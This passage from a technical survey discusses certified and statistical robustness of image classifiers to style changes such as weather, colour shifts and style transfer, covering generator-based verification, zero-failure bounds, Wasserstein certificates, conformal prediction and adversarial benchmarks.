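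In a real network the segment breaks into far more pieces. Yuan and colleagues point out that, for a fixed number of layers, the computation grows polynomially with the width of the network when the verifier handles a line, but can grow exponentially when it has to handle a whole region. The exact method requires the generator and the classifier to be piecewise linear, so GCERT replaces the sigmoid in the generator's last layer with two ReLUs that clip the colour values. Wu and colleagues instead keep the sigmoid and tighten the limits around it.

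The published results that use exact verification are for rotating, shifting and resizing MNIST digits, and verification took less than four seconds per image. For weather, Yuan and colleagues used a faster method that is sound but incomplete. For 500 dashcam pictures of 256 × 128 pixels, they tried to prove that a network's predicted steering angle stays the same as rain or fog increases. The table shows how often they succeeded.

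| Weather | Small (t up to 0.2) | Medium (t up to 0.5) | Heavy (t up to 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5% | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| Fog | 96.2% | 75.2% | 61.7% |

These pictures are much larger than CIFAR-10 images, and the ranges extend to heavy weather. Some proofs may have failed only because the limits were too wide. A steering network is not an image classifier, but the proof works the same way for both.

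GCERT can also calculate bounds on the share of a segment over which the network's answer stays the same. Yuan and colleagues changed the hair colour in one of two photographs given to a network that decides whether both show the same person. The decision stayed the same over at least 95.0% and at most 98.1% of the segment. This result is weaker than a certificate, which would require 100%, but more informative than a failed proof.

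The method for calculating such shares comes from GenProve, which Mirman and colleagues introduced in 2021. GenProve also passes a segment through a generator, but its segment connects the codes of two pictures, an original and an altered version. Yuan and colleagues object that the altered version may not exist and that the pictures in between can be wrong. Between two views of a face, the generator might change the person's gender as well as the angle. Between a digit and a copy turned by 30°, it might produce one turned by 90°. GCERT needs no second picture because it learns the style from whole collections of pictures, and it adds a training penalty meant to prevent such errors in the pictures in between.

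### Whether the continuity condition holds

The claim that GCERT is sound depends on this penalty. Yuan and colleagues require the generator G to be continuous, by which they mean that if two codes z and z′ are a distance d apart, the difference in meaning between G(z) and G(z′) must be at least d/C and at most Cd, for some constant C. The upper limit rules out sudden jumps, and the lower limit prevents different codes from producing the same picture.

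During training, the penalty takes two random codes and one between them, and pulls the picture from the middle code towards a weighted mix of the other two pictures. For a style, it does the same with different extents of that style. Yuan and colleagues state that this guarantees continuity, but training only makes the penalty small on the examples it samples. Proving that a finished generator is continuous would take a separate verification step, which no program could carry out as the condition stands, because the "difference in meaning" has no formula.

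They tested this property for four geometric changes (rotation, shifting, resizing and shearing). For each, they ran 10,000 checks on sampled points to see whether the pictures in between stayed within the intended range, and every check passed. They ran no such checks on styles, because it is hard to say what the correct picture at 40% rain would look like. The rain and fog certificates therefore rely on generators whose continuity nobody has verified.

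Even a continuous generator can be a poor model of rain. One that only tints the picture blue, a little more as t increases, meets the condition because it has no jumps and no two extents give the same picture. But it never produces a raindrop, a puddle or a reflection, so a certificate based on it would not cover them. Yuan and colleagues argue that if the segment missed an altered image, two different codes would have to produce the same picture. The blue tint is a counterexample if "altered image" means a photograph of real rain, so the claim of soundness makes sense only if the generator defines what rain looks like.

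Rotation shows the same problem more clearly because its correct result is known. Yuan and colleagues compared GCERT with DeepG for rotations of up to 30° and found that the average gap between the lower and upper limits on a pixel was 0.075 for GCERT and 0.120 for DeepG. They take the narrower limits as a sign of precision. But DeepG's limits provably contain every correctly rotated image, while GCERT's contain the generator's imitations of them, so the narrower limits are not necessarily an improvement.

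The training data further limit the guarantee. Yuan and colleagues say that GCERT cannot certify changes that the generator never saw in training. They suggest retraining the generator on any missing changes, for which a few dozen pictures may be enough. Retraining only helps with styles someone has thought of, so the guarantee still doesn't cover arbitrary styles. Separate certificates for rain and fog also don't cover the two together. The two extents vary independently, forming a rectangle instead of a line, so the fast exact method no longer applies.

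Unmatched collections can also cause a generator to change an image's content. If the rainy photographs contain fewer pedestrians than the sunny ones, the generator may learn to remove pedestrians as it adds rain. Requiring that the second generator can restore the original picture makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because the second generator may be able to recover pedestrians that a person can no longer see.

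A failed proof can at least help locate such faults. When a verifier finds a genuine counterexample, it returns a code that the generator turns into a picture for people to inspect. If they can still see a bird in the fog, the classifier needs work, but if they see a grey smear, the generator needs work. Wu and colleagues recommend having people check both the counterexamples and the changes that the generator has learned.

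### From generated images to real ones

A certificate for generated images can be extended to real ones if the classifier also withstands small pixel changes around every generated image. Suppose a verifier proves that

f(G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) + e) = y whenever ‖z‖ ≤ δ and ‖e‖ ≤ R,

where e is any pattern of pixel changes. Suppose also that a real foggy picture x̃ is within β of some image in the set, and that β is smaller than R. The difference between the two pictures is then one of the patterns e that the proof covers, so f(x̃) = y. Under these conditions, the generator's errors no longer matter.

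The difficulty is that β has to be very small. If every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image is off by a single brightness step out of 255, the L2 distance is already

√3,072 / 255 ≈ 0.22,

which is more than the standard benchmark radius of 0.14. An error of five steps, which people would hardly notice, gives 1.09. On a 224 × 224 image, an error of one step gives 1.5. The best deterministic ImageNet certificates described earlier reached only 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1, and they covered the surroundings of a single photograph instead of a whole set of generated ones.

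Weather with fine detail is harder still. A snowflake that turns ten pixels from mid-grey to white has an L2 size of about 2.7. If the generator puts that flake in the wrong place, β is at least 2.7. Two missing flakes raise this minimum to 3.9, which is more than pixel smoothing can certify with σ = 1 and 100,000 copies. A snow generator with a code of eight numbers can't come close enough to any particular snowy photograph, because eight numbers can't record where every flake is. Smooth changes such as brightness, blur and thin fog are better candidates.

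The proof also becomes harder. The verifier has to consider every pattern e as well as every code, so a CIFAR-10 problem with eight inputs grows to 3,080. If there is only a single extent t, one could avoid this by adapting Li and colleagues' method for rotation, using closely spaced extents instead of angles. The certified radius then has to exceed β plus the distance to the nearest chosen picture. Codes of eight numbers would require far too many pictures, as the eight parameters of a homography do.

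The certificate also needs a β that holds for every real picture it is meant to cover, and measuring β on sample pairs shows only how often it holds. Wong and Kolter's bound has the same limitation, since it holds with high probability and depends on a loss that can only be estimated. With their β, the extended certificate would be valid for most foggy photographs from the same source as the training pairs, but not for every foggy photograph.

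### Larger generators and smoothing

Verifiers have begun to work on larger generators. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark from the 2025 competition in which one network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance and a second estimates the distance from the picture. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but only five inputs, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. The tools had to prove that the estimated distance stays close to the requested one when all five inputs vary over small ranges. This problem has the same structure as a style certificate, except that the output is a distance instead of a class label.

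Another benchmark in the competition, from the developers of the verifier that Wu and colleagues used, combines a generator of sheared digits with an MNIST classifier. These networks have between 342,000 and 855,000 parameters. All these figures are the sizes of the networks entered, and the tools did not necessarily solve every problem. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems in the main track, but that total includes problems unrelated to generated images, such as those involving aircraft controllers and database indexes.

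Randomized smoothing can handle larger networks because it only has to run them. If the noise is added to the code instead of the pixels, the usual formula gives a radius measured as a distance between codes. Wong and Kolter had already used smoothing for learned perturbation sets. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to classifiers based on ResNet-50, using StyleGAN to generate pictures of birds and BigGAN to generate pictures from ten everyday classes.

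They compared ordinary classifiers with concept bottleneck models, which first detect features, such as a striped wing, and then choose a label from those features alone. On the ten everyday classes, the predictions of both kinds stayed the same for all 200 test images under every level of noise in the code. On the birds, the ordinary classifier generally had higher accuracy and larger certified radii, so interpretable features gave no general advantage.

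The figure of 100% is limited evidence about real photographs, because Zhang and colleagues tested only generated images on which both classifiers already agreed, and counted that shared answer as correct. They note that results may differ for real images that the generator can't produce. The certified changes were also small. With 1,000 noisy copies and the strongest noise they used, the radius cannot exceed about 0.75, while a typical StyleGAN code has a length of about 23. A step in a random direction may change the bird's posture as well as its colours, so the certificate doesn't separate style from content.

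In a second test, Zhang and colleagues smoothed over the features themselves. One layer of their generator lists features as present or absent, 15 of them for the birds. Each noisy copy reverses each feature with a fixed probability, and the certificate gives the number of features that can change without affecting the smoothed classifier's answer. With so few features, one could also check an ordinary classifier directly. There are only 576 ways to reverse at most three of 15 features, fewer than the 1,000 random copies, and running the classifier on all of them would give an answer for that generated image with no probability of error.

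A classifier should not always keep its answer when a feature changes. The colour of a wing or the shape of a beak can distinguish one species from another. If reversing such a feature turns a picture of one species into a picture of another, a classifier that keeps its answer is wrong. A certificate over features is therefore useful for style only if someone has first removed the features that determine the label.

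The generators in all these studies make a picture in a single pass. Diffusion models usually produce more realistic pictures, which would narrow the specification gap. But they need many passes through a large network, which makes bound propagation much harder. With 50 steps, the combined network would be 50 times as deep, and the verifier's limits could widen in every layer. If the model also adds fresh noise at each step, every value of that noise becomes another input. Smoothing avoids these problems because it needs only the generator's outputs, but 1,000 copies at 50 steps each would take 50,000 passes for one certificate.

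## Statistical guarantees for new styles

A certificate based on a generator covers only the styles that the generator has learned. A statistical guarantee can also cover styles that nobody has modelled, provided someone can sample them at random. Under this statistical reading of "arbitrary" style, the guarantee is weaker because it bounds the failure rate over a stated distribution and so allows some failures. A related guarantee bounds the loss of accuracy for every distribution close to a known one.

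### What an unbroken run of passes proves

Let D be the distribution of styles, for example the weather, light and cameras that a delivery company's vehicles encounter in a year. Say that the classifier fails in a style if its accuracy there is below 90%, and let p be the unknown share of styles in which it fails. If someone draws n styles independently from D, the chance that the classifier passes in all of them is

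(1 − p)ⁿ.

This chance shrinks as p grows. If all n styles pass, we can reject every value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. With 95% confidence, therefore,

p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The limit is about 1% for n = 300 and about 18% for n = 15. It is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 styles. The 95% describes the test rather than this particular classifier. If p were 18% or more, at most about one in 20 tests with 15 styles would end without a failure.

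The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the styles are or how large the network is. The Clopper–Pearson interval, used in randomized smoothing, still gives a bound when some of the tested styles cause failures. With one failure in 300 styles, the bound rises from 1.0% to 1.6%.

### Why more images don't help

Suppose a test uses 50,000 photographs in each of 15 styles, and the classifier labels all 750,000 pictures correctly. For a claim about new styles, n is the number of styles, 15, and the limit is 18%. Setting n = 750,000 would give a limit of 0.0004%, but it would wrongly treat the pictures as independent draws of a style, when each style is drawn once and shared by 50,000 pictures.

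This limit isn't too cautious. Suppose the classifier gets every picture wrong in 15% of all styles and every picture right in the rest. The chance that 15 random styles include none of the bad ones is 0.85¹⁵, or about 9%. In that case the classifier would get all 750,000 pictures right, and it would still make no errors if it were tested on 750 million pictures in the same 15 styles.

Testing more images per style shows more reliably whether the classifier passes in that style. With 100 images and a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy can easily be off by six percentage points, so a style near the passing threshold may be judged wrongly. Still, with 30,000 images in total, testing 300 styles with 100 images each reveals more about new styles than testing 15 styles with 2,000 each. If the claim is about single images rather than whole styles, one image in each of 300 random styles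 is enough. If the classifier gets all 300 right, its error rate on a random image in a random style is below 1% with 95% confidence.

### Why hand-picked styles don't count

The formula also fails if a researcher picks the styles, because they are then not a random sample from any distribution and there is no p to bound. A list such as fog, snow, blur and oil paint usually contains well-known changes that are easy to simulate. These styles may be harder or easier than those in use, and the test results can't show which.

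Even a test on randomly sampled styles loses its guarantee if developers repeat it and report only the best result. Suppose 20 classifiers each fail in 18% of styles, and each takes a separate test with 15 random styles. Each has a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 64%. If the developers then choose that classifier and quote its score, they can no longer claim 95% confidence. They would need to test it again on a fresh random sample of styles.

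For the delivery company, a proper sample could be randomly chosen moments from the past year's recordings. Two frames from the same drive share their weather, so they shouldn't count as separate draws, and neither should frames from two vehicles in the same storm. Even with such a sample, the limit applies only to the past year's conditions, not to a new camera or a city with different weather.

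### Accepting a small share of failures

The same idea can apply to a single image. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, put a probability distribution on the perturbation set and require only that the classifier fail on a share of at most ρ:

Pr(f(x′) ≠ y) ≤ ρ, where x′ is a random image from S(x).

An ordinary certificate allows no failures, but with ρ = 0.01 the classifier may be wrong on up to 1% of the altered images. This partly solves the problem of overlapping sets. If the sets for a bird and a bicycle share only whiteouts, and these make up less than 1% of each set, a classifier can meet the weaker requirement for both pictures.

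Robey and colleagues argue that training against the worst alteration overcompensates for rare events. They instead train to reduce a milder measure, the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of the alterations. With 100 equally likely fog settings and ρ = 0.05, training ignores the five largest losses and reduces the sixth largest. They prove that in high-dimensional settings a classifier can meet this requirement without losing accuracy on unaltered data. Training for it also needs no more examples than ordinary training, whereas training for the worst case can need arbitrarily many.

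The CIFAR-10 experiments, which used pixel changes rather than changes of style, tested whether classifiers were right on 99% of the images within a given pixel distance. The method beat every alternative by six percentage points. The theory also covers learned perturbation sets, such as those of Wong and Kolter, but the generator's errors remain a problem there.

### Estimating very small failure rates

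Showing that ρ is tiny takes many samples. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021) try to avoid needing so many in *CC-Cert* by using more information from each sample. The zero-failure bound depends only on whether the label changed, while *CC-Cert* also measures how close it came to changing.

For an image x, let d be half the gap between the two highest class probabilities. If the classifier gives "goldfinch" 0.9 and "canary" 0.1, then d = 0.4. Let Z be the largest change in any class probability when a random transformation alters the image. The label can change only if Z is at least 0.4, since "goldfinch" would have to lose at least that much or a rival would have to gain it. For any positive number t,

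Pr(Z ≥ d) ≤ (average of e^(tZ)) / e^(td).

This is the Chernoff–Cramér bound. If Z never exceeded 0.1, setting t = 100 would give e¹⁰/e⁴⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

Nobody knows the true average of e^(tZ), so Pautov and colleagues estimate it:

1. Apply 200 random transformations to the image and calculate the bound from their average, using the best of 500 values of t.
2. Repeat this 30 times with fresh transformations.
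3. Take the largest of the 30 results and divide it by 0.9 as a safety margin.

The method works on any classifier and, unlike smoothing, doesn't slow it down in use. The table shows some of the results for 500 CIFAR-10 images. The third column gives the share of images that the classifier labelled correctly at every setting on a fixed grid. The last two columns give the share that it labelled correctly with an estimated failure probability below the stated limit.

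| Change | Training | Correct on the whole grid | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | Ordinary | 58.4% | 55.2% | 47.8% |
| Brightness, ±40% | On altered copies | 65.0% | 61.8% | 55.4% |
| Contrast, ±40% | Ordinary | 91.6% | 69.6% | 62.4% |
| Contrast, ±40% | On altered copies | 88.0% | 74.2% | 67.0% |
| Gaussian blur | Ordinary | 12.2% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
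| Gaussian blur | On altered copies | 60.4% | 57.8% | 57.2% |

Training on blurred copies made a large difference. When brightness and contrast changed together, neither classifier had any image with a failure probability below one in 10,000.

There is reason to doubt the figures in the last column. With 95% confidence, 6,000 passes with no failures limit the failure rate to one in 2,000, but *CC-Cert* claims a limit five million times lower from the same number of samples. The difference comes from an assumption about unsampled settings. The theorem requires the standard deviation of e^(tZ) to be roughly equal to its average, which excludes very rare but very large changes.

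Suppose Z is 0.1 at almost every setting but 0.5 at one setting in 100,000, where the label changes. There is a 94% chance that all 6,000 samples miss the bad settings. If they do, the method with t = 100 reports a failure probability of about one in ten trillion, which is too low by a factor of 100 million. The standard deviation of e^(tZ) is more than 300 times its average, but the samples do not show this. A safety test should catch images like this one, which fail only in a narrow band of settings.

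One published result points to the same weakness. When size and brightness changed together, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier got 10.2% of images right at every grid setting, yet 10.4% had an estimated failure probability below one in 10 billion. If both figures refer to the same 500 images, at least one image with such a low estimate was misclassified at a setting on the coarse grid. The estimate could still be right if the failure lies at the very edge of the range, but it may also be wrong. The zero-failure bound needs far more samples but does not rely on the estimate's assumption, so it is the safer choice when running the classifier takes little compute.

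### When an adversary picks the style

A failure rate of 1% offers little protection against someone who looks for the failures. Suppose a website uses a classifier to block certain pictures, and a user tries photo filters until one gets a banned picture through. If 1% of the filters work, 299 random attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one that works. At that failure rate, an attacker needs about as many random tests to find a failure as the zero-failure calculation requires to establish the 1% limit.

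A lower rate makes random attempts hopeless, but an attacker who can inspect the network or query it many times doesn't have to search at random. With small pixel changes, for example, attacks find adversarial examples even though these may occupy only a tiny part of the norm ball. Robey and colleagues cite evidence for such tiny regions as a reason to disregard them, but the same evidence is worrying for a system under attack. Pautov and colleagues leave the gap between random and worst-case transformations as an open question.

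Measuring the failure rate seems sensible for a camera on a delivery vehicle, because fog and other natural changes of style don't target the classifier's weaknesses. This is the usual defence of statistical guarantees, but it doesn't apply to content filters, face recognition at a border or any other system that someone gains from fooling. It also fails if the distribution changes, as when a fleet moves north and sees more snow.

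Even without an adversary, the average failure rate can hide how failures cluster. If the classifier always fails in fog and never fails otherwise, and 1% of driving takes place in fog, the failure rate is 1%. But on a foggy morning the classifier fails in every vehicle in the area at once, and a second camera running the same classifier fails too. An operator would therefore want to know which styles cause failures as well as the overall failure rate.

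### Certificates for all nearby distributions

The zero-failure bound assumes that D stays the same. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on how much overall accuracy can drop under any distribution within a certain distance of D, even one that an adversary has chosen. Because the limit applies to overall accuracy, the classifier's answer on any single picture may still change.

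These guarantees use the Wasserstein distance, also called transport distance, to measure how far apart two distributions are. The transport distance ε is the average size of the alterations needed to turn the original collection of pictures into the new one, when the pictures are matched to make that average as small as possible. Matching two pictures with different labels counts as an infinitely large alteration, so labels have to stay the same. An average of 1 could mean that every picture changes by 1, or that one picture in ten changes by 10 and the others don't change.

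The size of an alteration depends on the type of change:

- For colour, the change multiplies the red, green and blue values by 2 to the power of three settings, then rescales the image so that its highest value is 1. The size is the L2 norm of the settings. Doubling red and halving green, for example, has a size of √2, or about 1.41.
- For hue, it is the angle by which all hues rotate.
- For brightness and saturation, the change adds a multiple of the image's mean to each quantity and rescales the result. The size is the sum of the two settings. The proof doesn't allow negative settings, so it covers these shifts in one direction only.

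The classifier alters each image with a random setting and labels it once, without a majority vote. Suppose the random colour settings have a standard deviation of σ, and two versions of a picture differ by a colour shift of size r. Their random settings then form two bell curves with centres r apart. Where the curves overlap, the network receives the same altered images with the same probability. Its chance of a correct answer can therefore differ only by the area of one curve that lies outside the other, which is

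ψ(r) = 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1.

ψ rises ever more slowly as r grows, so its average over all the pictures is at most ψ of the average shift. It follows that

accuracy on the new distribution ≥ accuracy on the original − ψ(ε).

For ε = 1, accuracy can fall by at most 4 percentage points with σ = 10 and by at most 47 with σ = 0.8. Stronger noise gives a much better guarantee, provided the network can still recognise the pictures.

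On CIFAR-10, the two highest certified accuracies don't depend on the distance. For hue, Kumar and colleagues rotate each image's hue by a random angle drawn uniformly from the full circle. All hue-shifted versions of a picture produce the same distribution of images, so ψ is 0 and the certified accuracy is 87.9% for any hue shift. For colour, they pick one of the three channels at random, rescale it and discard the other two, which gives 87.1% for any colour shift. Both methods are random forms of invariance by construction, so they too discard colour information that some tasks need.

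Kumar and colleagues needed about 25 seconds to certify a classifier's accuracy with 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so the samples must reuse images, much as the 750,000 photographs reused 15 styles. This barely affects the result, because with 10,000 independent images the margin of error at 87% accuracy would be about one percentage point instead of a third of a point.

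A more serious limitation is that anyone relying on the certificate must know that the real shift is no larger than ε. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, a later version of the work, point out that nobody has to calculate the distance to the new distribution, because the certificate holds for all distributions within ε. If a picture contains a single snowflake that no colour setting could produce, its distance from the original is infinite. If 1% of the pictures are like this, the average distance is infinite too, and the theorem no longer applies to the collection as a whole, although one can set these pictures aside and count them all as errors. Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future work because their distances are fixed formulas that may not suit such complicated changes.

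Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, claim a more general bound, which adds ρL to the original error. Here ρ is the transport distance between the original and new images, ignoring their labels, and L limits how fast the loss can change as the classifier's input changes. The bound is false as stated. A classifier that answers "bird" to everything has L = 0, because its output never changes. If half the original pictures show birds and half show bicycles, its error rate is 50%, and the bound implies that no shift can raise it. But on a new collection with only bicycles, the error rate is 100%, even though every picture is still correctly labelled. The proof compares the losses on two images as if both had the first image's label. Kumar and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating images with different labels as infinitely far apart.

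### Returning several labels

A classifier that is unsure can also return a set of labels, such as "goldfinch or canary". Conformal prediction chooses the size of these sets so that they contain the correct label with a stated probability, called the coverage. For 95% coverage, the procedure is:

1. Collect 999 labelled images that the classifier hasn't been trained on. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to its correct label.
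2. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new image, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new image comes from the same distribution, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore falls within the threshold with a probability of at least 950/1,000, whichever network is used. But this probability is an average over all images. If 10% of the images are foggy, coverage would still be 95% if the sets contained the correct label for every clear image but only half of the foggy ones.

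A change of style breaks the argument because the new score is no longer equally likely to fall at each rank. If the probability of any event differs by at most τ between the old and new distributions, the coverage is still at least 95% − τ. This bound is useless for most changes of style. For example, a simple program can tell foggy images from clear ones, so τ is near 1. Bounding the change in the distribution of scores instead of images would be enough, but measuring that change requires labelled images in the new style.

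Transport distance gives a more useful bound. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues holds for any measure of success between 0 and 1, including whether the prediction set contains the correct label. If the procedure applies the same random colour shifts during calibration and in use, a shift of average size ε lowers coverage by at most ψ(ε). With σ = 10 and ε = 1, the loss is at most 4 points, so calibrating for 99% coverage guarantees at least 95% after the shift.

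Calibrating for higher coverage makes the sets larger. Suppose the classifier gives a picture 0.88 for "goldfinch", 0.08 for "canary" and 0.03 for "lemon". If the threshold for 95% coverage is 0.95, the set contains the labels with a probability of at least 0.05, which are "goldfinch" and "canary". If calibrating for 99% raises the threshold to 0.98, the set also includes "lemon". At ε = 1.25 the possible loss of coverage reaches 5 points, so guaranteeing 95% would require calibrating for 100%. Without further assumptions, only a set of all the labels can guarantee 100% coverage, which for ImageNet means 1,000 labels per picture.

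If the styles are a random sample, conformal prediction can also cover new ones without any bound on the shift. The procedure finds the threshold that gives 95% coverage in each of 15 random styles, then uses the highest. A new style's threshold is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 16, so the chance that it exceeds the other 15 is at most 1/16, or about 6%. This is lower than the 18% from the zero-failure bound because it is an average over all possible samples of 15 styles, whereas the 18% holds with 95% confidence for the sample at hand. Reducing the chance to 5% requires 19 styles, however many photographs each has.

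The hardest sampled style determines the size of the prediction sets for all the others. If one of the 15 styles is fog so thick that the classifier does no better than chance, the threshold has to admit labels that the classifier gives almost no probability. The sets for clear photographs may then grow too, even though the classifier classifies those photographs easily.

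## Testing for style failures with benchmarks, adversarial search and human judges

A random sample of styles is hard to obtain, so most tests of style robustness use styles that researchers have picked or searched for. The results give no bound on how often a classifier fails in new styles. But these tests find failures, and unlike bound propagation, they work on networks of any size.

### Fixed benchmarks

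Several collections test ImageNet classifiers on changes of style:

- ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. They include noise, blur, simulated weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression.
- Stylized-ImageNet, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses style transfer to repaint each photograph in the manner of a randomly chosen painting.
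- ImageNet-Instagram applies 20 of the photo-sharing app's filters.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each ImageNet class, which its creators found through Google image searches.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions of ImageNet's objects, such as paintings and cartoons.

Wu and colleagues, who studied feature statistics, tested a standard ResNet-50 on pictures of a goldfinch. It gave "goldfinch" a probability of 99.9% on the original photograph, 89.6% on one with an Instagram filter and 57.4% on one with a corruption from ImageNet-C. On a style-transferred picture, its top answer was "gong", at 16.2%. Its accuracy over whole collections was 76.1% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, 67.2% with Instagram filters, 24.1% on sketches and 7.4% after style transfer.

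Geirhos and colleagues linked such failures to texture bias, the tendency of networks trained on ImageNet to rely more on texture than on shape. A network with this bias might call an armchair with a zebra-print cover a zebra. Style transfer replaces an object's texture with that of the painting, removing the information the network relies on most. Training on Stylized-ImageNet encourages a network to use shape instead.

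Stylized-ImageNet gives each repainted picture the label of the original photograph, but style transfer can make an object unrecognisable even to people. A low score therefore doesn't always reflect a flaw in the network, and the 7.4% is best compared with human accuracy on the same pictures rather than with 100%.

### Styles that the training data already contained

These scores come from a 2015 architecture trained only on ImageNet, so they don't show how well the best classifiers of 2026 would do. They are also hard to compare with the scores of newer models. Sketches are an unfamiliar style to a network trained almost entirely on photographs, but many newer models, including CLIP, were trained on images from across the web. The pictures in ImageNet-Sketch came from Google searches, so the training data of such a model may well include them, and filtered photographs are even more common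 online.

Developers can find and delete copies of the test pictures in the training data, but sketches still aren't a new style for a model that has learned from a million others. Its score is useful if it will have to classify sketches, but doesn't show how well it would perform on a style that its training data lacked, such as images from a new kind of night-vision camera.

To measure how well a classifier handles a style it has never seen, developers would have to remove every example of that style from the training data, retrain the model and test it on the style. This is impractical for the largest models, and the result would apply to only one style. Higher benchmark scores in a new generation of models may therefore mean only that the training data cover more styles.

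### Training on restyled pictures

The simplest way to raise these scores is to add restyled pictures to the training data. In *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (2020), Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues (not the group that described the smoothing procedure) investigated why this helps. They trained ResNet-18 networks on photographs and restyled copies, then measured accuracy under the ImageNet-C corruptions.

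On a collection of 120,000 pictures of ten materials, copying the style of other photographs helped about as much as copying the style of paintings. The gains generally shrank when the photograph that supplied the style had to show the same material or object as the original. Lin and colleagues conclude that the style pictures need to differ enough from the originals but don't have to be art. However, a common measure of the difference in style between the original and the restyled copy did not predict how robust the network became, so developers can't use it to decide how much variety is enough.

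Training on real paintings also improved robustness, especially when the network had separate final layers for paintings and photographs. But training on photographs restyled as paintings made networks robust to different changes, so restyled photographs are not a full substitute for real paintings.

### Training on the worst feature statistics

Wu and colleagues turned their search for harmful feature statistics into a training method, Adversarial Batch Normalization (AdvBN), which runs the search before each training step and needs no new pictures. The map in the earlier example, with values 2 and 6, had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. If the search multiplies the mean by 1.5 and the standard deviation by 0.5, the values become 5 and 7. The later layers then learn to give the correct label for both the original and altered maps.

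In the main experiments, each factor could range from −0.1 to 2.1, so the search could remove a map's contrast altogether or double it. Wu and colleagues started from a trained ResNet-50 and retrained its later layers for 20 passes through the data. The table compares the result with other kinds of training. CutMix pastes part of one training picture into another, and AugMix trains on mixtures of altered images. The ImageNet-C score adjusts errors for the difficulty of each corruption, so it isn't the percentage of mistakes.

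| Training | Style transfer | Sketches | Instagram filters | ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.4% | 24.1% | 67.2% | 76.7 |
| Including Stylized-ImageNet | 10.4% | 26.9% | 68.5% | 73.8 |
| AdvBN | 11.9% | 27.9% | 69.5% | 72.7 |
| CutMix | 5.3% | 23.8% | 70.3% | 74.7 |
| AugMix | 11.2% | 28.5% | 70.4% | 68.4 |
| AugMix and AdvBN | 13.6% | 28.7% | 71.1% | 64.6 |

AdvBN improved every score, but the network still misclassified 88% of the style-transferred pictures. The 10.4% in the second row is surprisingly low for a network trained on such pictures, and may be due to details of its training schedule.

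The method also helped with simulated weather. Wu and colleagues trained a network to label every pixel of street scenes, using only pictures of a city in spring. The method raised the network's score for overlap between predicted and true regions from 49.5% to 55.1% in fog and from 49.7% to 55.4% at night.

A training method can make a network better at one style and worse at another. CutMix helped with filters but made the network worse at style-transferred pictures. Adding AdvBN to AugMix improved the overall ImageNet-C score, and at the highest severity it cut the error rate under Gaussian noise from 94% to 84%. But under motion blur the error rate rose from 71% to 80%. Someone who looked only at the average would miss that increase, and a classifier for a camera on a moving vehicle might do better without AdvBN.

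AdvBN comes closer to a certificate than ordinary training on altered pictures, because it searches for the worst case within a defined range. But the search takes only six steps and can miss the true worst case. Training also reduces the average error without guaranteeing the right answer for any particular picture. Even a proof that covered every permitted factor would apply to altered feature maps, and a real foggy photograph may produce maps that no permitted factors can match. Wu and colleagues warn practitioners not to expect the benchmark gains to carry over to their own settings.

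### Searching for alterations that fool a classifier

A benchmark applies the same alterations to every classifier, while an adversarial search tailors them to a particular one. An optimization program adjusts the settings of a change, such as the colours of different regions, the texture of a surface or the code that a generative model turns into a picture. It tries to increase the classifier's error, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The search can use diffusion models that are far too large for bound propagation, because it has to find only one combination of settings that fools the classifier, whereas a verifier has to rule out all of them.

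Attackers don't always need access to the classifier they want to fool, because pictures that fool one network often fool others. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model to alter 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs to fool one known network, then tested them on ten others. The average success rate on those ten was 62.7% when the known network was a ResNet-50, 65.0% when it was a Swin-B, 56.6% for a Mixer-B and 43.0% for an Inception-v3. On the known networks, the rates were between 96% and 98%.

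Training against small pixel changes offered little protection. Pictures designed to fool Mixer-B also fooled four networks trained this way, on average 62.8% of the time. Programs that try to clean up a picture before classification lowered the attack's success rate on Mixer-B by only 5 to 8 percentage points.

These rates probably include some ordinary mistakes, since the same results list a "success" rate of 10.6% for unaltered photographs. More basically, an altered picture should count as a success only if its correct label has stayed the same. Pan and colleagues use two automated scores for image quality, but neither measures what label people would give the picture. One compares an altered picture with its original, and the other compares whole collections of pictures. The search also optimizes partly for the first score, so a good value partly reflects that optimization.

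### Contests judged by people

In the bird-or-bicycle contest that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2018, human judges decide what an attacker's picture shows. A classifier loses if it makes even one confident mistake on a picture that every judge labels the same way, but abstaining on an attacker's picture never counts as a mistake.

Several rules strengthen the search for mistakes. Attackers receive the classifier's code and its trained weights, so a defence can't rely on secrecy. New entries must withstand every adversarial picture submitted against earlier entries, and the organisers collect and publish new attacks each week.

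Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with attacks fixed in advance. They expected many entries to do well against those attacks without resisting others, which is also a weakness of fixed benchmarks. They would begin the main contest only once researchers could conclusively beat the warm-up attacks. In their 2018 paper, they ask for comments on the rules and report no results from the main contest, so the paper shows how such a test could work but not whether any classifier would pass.

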